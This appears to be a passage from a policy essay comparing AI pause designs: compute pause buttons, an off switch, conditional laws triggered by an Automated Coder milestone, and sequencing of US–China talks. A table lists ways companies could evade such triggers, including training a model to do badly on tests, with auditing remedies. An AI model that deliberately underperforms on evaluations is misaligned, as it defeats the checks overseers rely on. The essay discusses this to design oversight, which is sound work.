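Critics had objected to the petition as soon as it appeared. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that the companies "could just stop". The petition partly answers both, because its signatories want tools for slowing everyone down together and say that competition makes stopping alone very hard. But Sinofsky still has a point, because a chief executive gives up nothing by asking the government to develop tools. The endorsements are therefore weak evidence that the companies would accept a slowdown once those tools existed.

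### A pause button and an off switch

The petition does not specify the tools. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop training runs above a chosen size. It would combine chips built to stop at a set amount of computation, a worldwide chip registry, identity checks on buyers of computing power, and limits on how many chips factories may make and export. One co-author works at PauseAI.

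One paper compares a pause on AI training to income tax. A tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold some of it from wages, and auditors look for cheats afterwards. A pause needs the same three parts. If governments set a limit but can't enforce it, companies will ignore it, and if governments enforce it without audits, companies will hide their training runs.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would base the limit on computing power rather than on tests of what a model can do. Regulators can measure computing power before the model exists. Tests are designed to find dangers that somebody has already thought of, but regulators would still use them to adjust the limit. For instance, if a new model matched an older one with half the computation, an expert panel could lower the limit. The plan depends on technical progress, international cooperation and political will, and its designers take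 none of these for granted.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) make a similar request on behalf of MIRI's governance team. They would prefer a halt, but they mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt". Their "Off Switch" is the technology, laws and institutions that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI development worldwide. That authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states.

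A government might use the switch to shut down one rogue system, stop a particular kind of training for a few months, or join a moratorium lasting decades. Barnett and Scher suggest that a basic version could work inside the United States alone. Their list of about 400 research questions includes who should control the switch and how to balance the harm of a false alarm against the danger of acting too late.

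This kind of capacity is useful even if nobody ever orders a halt. A chip registry would help officials catch smugglers, and an emergency plan for a rogue AI system would also help against terrorists who misused one. People who think extinction is unlikely therefore have reasons to support this capacity. The technology needs a lot of work, though, and a government that had it could still refuse to use it.

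### Laws that wait for a condition

A conditional proposal takes effect only when a stated trigger occurs, so legislators can decide in advance what will happen. Under one 2023 proposal, every country would immediately pass a law banning the training or use of systems larger than GPT-4 from 2025, unless an international body with the power to reject them had reviewed them. If governments failed to create that body, the ban would apply automatically. Companies that usually resist international oversight would then have had a strong reason to lobby for it.

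No such ban was in force at the start of 2025. The design is still clever, but it relies on legislators not postponing the deadline. If a company can persuade Congress to keep delaying the ban a year at a time, it doesn't need to help create a regulator.

Other conditional proposals take effect when AI reaches specified capabilities. Their supporters argue that more people will agree to stop building very dangerous AI than will agree to stop building AI now, and that a later pause would let safety researchers work with more capable models. Nobody has to give up anything on the day the law passes. However, a list of test scores is harder to campaign on than the slogan "pause AI".

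We can compare the two approaches with the invented values used earlier, in which a well-run pause is worth 100 units. A campaign that raises the chance of an immediate pause by 0.1 percentage points gains 0.1 units. Suppose that the same effort would raise the chance of a conditional law by 0.5 points, because fewer people oppose it. If f is the chance that the trigger works in time and the government obeys it, the second campaign gains

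0.005 × f × 100 = 0.5f.

The conditional law is the better choice if f, the chance that its trigger works, is above 20 per cent. An advocate who expects lawyers and lobbyists to defeat nine triggers out of ten should ask for the immediate pause, even though it is five times harder to promote.

### One trigger, worked through

The AI Futures Project proposed a suitable trigger in *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week after the petition. The trigger is a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which AI companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. The group is confident that governments should be restricting frontier development aggressively by about then.

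To write this milestone into law, Congress would first have to decide who measures it. Auditors can't observe it directly, because no company has to choose between its engineers and its AI. A company that admitted reaching it would also bring the restrictions on itself. The auditors would therefore need a measurable substitute, such as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The AI Futures Project would add private tests that companies can't prepare for. The auditors would also need access to models that companies use only internally, since those models will probably reach the milestone first.

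Once a model reached the chosen score, the company would have to use all its computing power to serve customers. It could keep earning money from existing models but couldn't train new ones. The AI Futures Project treats this pause as a stopgap. The government could later replace it with the split between customers, safety research and other work described earlier, or with a rule that keeps the newest models out of AI research.

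A company could try to avoid the restrictions in several ways, most of which the AI Futures Project anticipates:

| Evasion | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Train the model to do badly on the tests | Retrain it briefly on research tasks to reveal its ability, and have AI auditors search the company's work for signs of cheating |
| Pay an outside firm to produce training data with the company's own models | Forbid the company to buy AI-generated data |
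| Train later models on records of customers' use | Forbid training on customers' data |
| Produce large amounts of training data before the limit starts | Start the limit without notice, which would help only partly |

Companies may also find it easier to delay the auditors than to deceive them. If the auditors need three months to confirm a result and a court suspends the order for another three, Congress has to set the trigger at least six months of progress below the level it wants to prevent. Six months of progress at the current pace may be too small a margin if AI is speeding up AI research, because each month then brings more progress than the last. A lower trigger is safer but loses some of the political advantage, because companies that expect to reach it within weeks will fight it as hard as an immediate pause.

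Timing may already be a problem for this trigger. When the AI Futures Project published the idea, its members' median forecasts for Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030, and the group has since moved its forecasts earlier. If a law took effect in 2028, the event meant to trigger it might already have happened.

Regulators could instead use a trigger based on risk. The AI Futures Project originally thought the ideal system would have independent assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe and would keep it below a limit, such as 1 per cent a month. By December, however, Lifland was arguing against pacing based on companies' safety cases for the time being, and preferred limits on the computing power used for AI research. An assessor's estimate measures the danger more directly than computing power does, but it is much easier to dispute, and a company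 could do so for months.

### Pause, negotiate, resume if talks fail

The AI Futures Project has also changed its mind about the order of events. Its long-range plan from July, set out in *AI 2040* and known as Plan A, is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China reach an agreement before either seriously regulates its own companies. AI development then continues slowly, though Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan still allows very fast economic growth.

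A few weeks later, the AI Futures Project suggested that it might be better to start with American rules and extend them to other countries. Lifland's December proposal, described earlier, puts an American pause first. Talks would then aim for a slowdown like Plan A or a longer halt like MIRI's. If the talks failed, American companies would resume slowly while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

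The last step makes the pause easier to defend. Suppose that a worldwide agreement is worth 100 units and a failed attempt is worth −10, because American companies lose much of their lead. If a is the chance that talks succeed, the attempt is worthwhile when

100a − 10(1 − a) > 0,

which means when a is above about 9 per cent. If the government can halve the damage by resuming promptly, a has to be only about 5 per cent. An advocate who is pessimistic about China can therefore support the attempt, as long as the government would really stop the pause when talks failed.

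How long the talks could last depends on the American lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, since much of its progress depends on theirs. MIRI's estimate is six months, and nobody has tested either figure.

Someone would also have to decide when the talks had failed. China could gain by prolonging them while its companies caught up, and American companies could gain by calling them hopeless after a week. If Congress set a deadline, Chinese negotiators would know how long to stall. A better rule might let the pause continue only while China met dated commitments, such as declaring its largest data centres within 60 days and admitting inspectors within 120.

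Barnett and Scher also consider a domestic halt followed by negotiations. They think it would gain time and show, by making a sacrifice, that the United States takes the danger seriously. But if the American lead is small, they think the two countries would probably have to stop together. MIRI's draft treaty also includes a gradual version, and Scher and colleagues describe stages from the present situation to the full agreement.

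A long agreement could also create an overhang of chips that companies were not using for frontier training. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes a deterrent it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". This might make both governments reluctant to break the agreement, but it would also give each a new reason to fear the other.

### What can go wrong with an option

A government may never use the power it has prepared. The AI Futures Project worries that if the plan is to wait for the Automated Coder milestone, the government could change its mind in the meantime, or companies could pass more dangerous milestones before it agreed that this one had arrived. It therefore proposes practising early. Companies would start by devoting 5 to 20 per cent of their computing power to published safety research, and the government would choose auditors and settle their access before an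 emergency.

Practice would expose technical problems, but it can't force a reluctant president to act. A law that takes effect automatically helps more because opponents would need a majority to stop it, though they would still have the money and motive to try.

Governments could also abuse the power to stop AI development. A president could shut down a company that had criticised him, and a group of powerful states could keep advanced AI for themselves. Barnett and Scher admit the risk and favour a treaty that binds every member equally. Even so, they rate the risk of the world getting stuck with a bad regime as medium under an off switch and halt, which is no lower than under continued light regulation. They expect that risk to be higher if the US government races for sole control of AI.

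Some designs are easier to abuse than others. The AI Futures Project points out that a company can't prove bias if an official simply judges its models too risky, while a limit on computing power applies to all companies in the same way. This concern is already practical. Nolan reports that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted some frontier models and released others with few rules and little transparency. Campaigners who want an off switch should also ask for rules on its use, including a published threshold, a right of appeal and an expiry date for any order.

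Securing the option to take a measure can also become a substitute for taking it. In a clause-by-clause critique of the petition, Soares liked its admission that society might need to buy time, but thought phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers imagine ordinary security faults when many signatories feared the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the petition was too soft but doubted that a blunter one would have attracted the same people. Both can be right, because some people may have signed only because the wording was vague.

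Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* raised a related problem by asking what "pacing" meant. A government could fund a few research grants, hold a conference and say that it had done what the petition requested. Advocates can make this harder by asking the government to appoint auditors by June and test them on two companies by December, which they can check, rather than to "support an international effort".

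### Asking now, or saving the only attempt

Some people who might support a pause later oppose one now, because they think society may get only one attempt. If governments paused AI development for six months and nothing terrible happened, voters might conclude that the warnings were false. Governments might then refuse to pause again when AI was speeding up its own development tenfold and the extra months would be far more useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", whose supporters want to choose its start and length carefully. The leading laboratory could do this alone, by using its lead to work on safety when the danger was greatest.

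Elmore rejects the idea that we get only one attempt. She argues that a pause becomes more popular as people get used to hearing about it, that nobody can reliably time a political demand, and that anyone who wants a pause at some point has to start asking for it now. She suspects that people repeat the argument for waiting because it lets them carry on as before.

Her point about timing is persuasive. More than three years passed between the 2023 letter and the bills of September 2026, so campaigners who wait for the perfect moment will miss it. The evidence for growing popularity is weaker, because polls have been flat since 2023.

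The events of 2026 also give some reason to doubt that a first attempt uses up all the political will. According to Nolan, the government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June and then forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after finding that it had similar capabilities. But these measures affected a few products for a few weeks, and a six-month halt to all frontier training would cost far more and provoke much more opposition.

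Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate campaigning for a pause from starting one. A campaigner can accept Elmore's argument for beginning the campaign and still want to delay the pause itself, out of worry that there will be only one attempt. That campaigner can ask today for a law that would start a pause later, once a specified condition is met.

The argument for waiting has also weakened by its own standard. In 2023, its supporters wanted to save the attempt until AI was accelerating AI research. Amodei says this has begun, and Lifland's group expects full automation soon. Anyone who still wants to wait in December 2026 should say what they are waiting for and how they would recognise it.

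### Who should ask for what

Different organisations can promote different designs. A protest group can explain a halt to the public, former officials can draft a testing law, and engineers can work on monitoring chips. Dividing the work makes sense when the tasks need different skills or reach different audiences. A company employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would probably not have signed a call for a ban, and few people are likely to march for better auditing standards.

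Separate campaigns make less sense when they compete for the same scarce opportunity. A backbench MP with one chance to introduce a bill can't use it for both a ban and a testing law. Two groups that each have half an hour with the same overworked official may do better to agree on one request. A coalition that hopes to retreat from a large demand to a smaller one also has to make both demands itself, as the requester did in Cialdini's experiments.

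When a modest proposal creates something that a stronger one would need, supporters of the two have little reason to fight each other. Lifland disagrees with Amodei about a pause, but he supports three of Amodei's proposals: compulsory risk assessments, independent testing, and evaluators inside companies who have roughly the same access as employees. Those evaluators could enforce a testing law next year and check compliance with a pause later.

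However, the details of a modest law can undermine other groups' proposals. Companies sometimes support federal rules only if they override stricter state laws. Amodei opposes this for most safety rules, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling". Groups that want testing could promise to reject this condition and any clause that prevents regulators from limiting training later. In return, groups that want a halt could stop calling testing worthless and judge each bill by whether it leaves room for stricter rules.

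Advocates of different proposals can disagree openly. A moderate who thinks a halt would be a mistake should say so and explain why, but if she calls everyone who fears extinction a crank, she damages other proposals as well as the halt. A campaigner for a halt who accuses moderates of working for the companies does similar harm. Each group should make clear that it speaks only for itself, so that a legislator who dislikes one proposal has less excuse to reject the others.

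A funder's next dollar may not do the most good when spent on the best proposal. The chance of a successful pause is w × s, where w is the chance that governments want a pause and s is the chance that it works if they do. If a successful pause is worth V, raising w by one percentage point adds 0.01 × s × V, and raising s by one point adds 0.01 × w × V. If V is 100 units, w is 10 per cent and s is 40 per cent, the extra point of w is worth 0.4 units and the extra point of s is worth 0.1. The funder should then pay for persuading governments rather than for technical readiness, unless raising s by a point costs less than a quarter as much as raising w by one.

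On these numbers, building capacity first and leaving its use for later has a weakness, because an off switch adds little if hardly anyone will ever want to press it. But political will can rise within weeks of an accident, while secure monitoring hardware may take years to build. If an accident raised w to 50 per cent, a point of readiness would be worth 0.5 units, but it would be too late to add much readiness. The funder should therefore use the value of w expected when the equipment would be ready, not today's.

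The funder also has to ask what would happen without the grant. If three groups are already drafting treaties and nobody is working out how to test for Automated Coder, funding a fourth treaty is probably a poor use of the money, even if the funder thinks a treaty is the best proposal. A small grant might pay for an engineer to run a trial audit inside a willing company, which would show whether the trigger can be measured.
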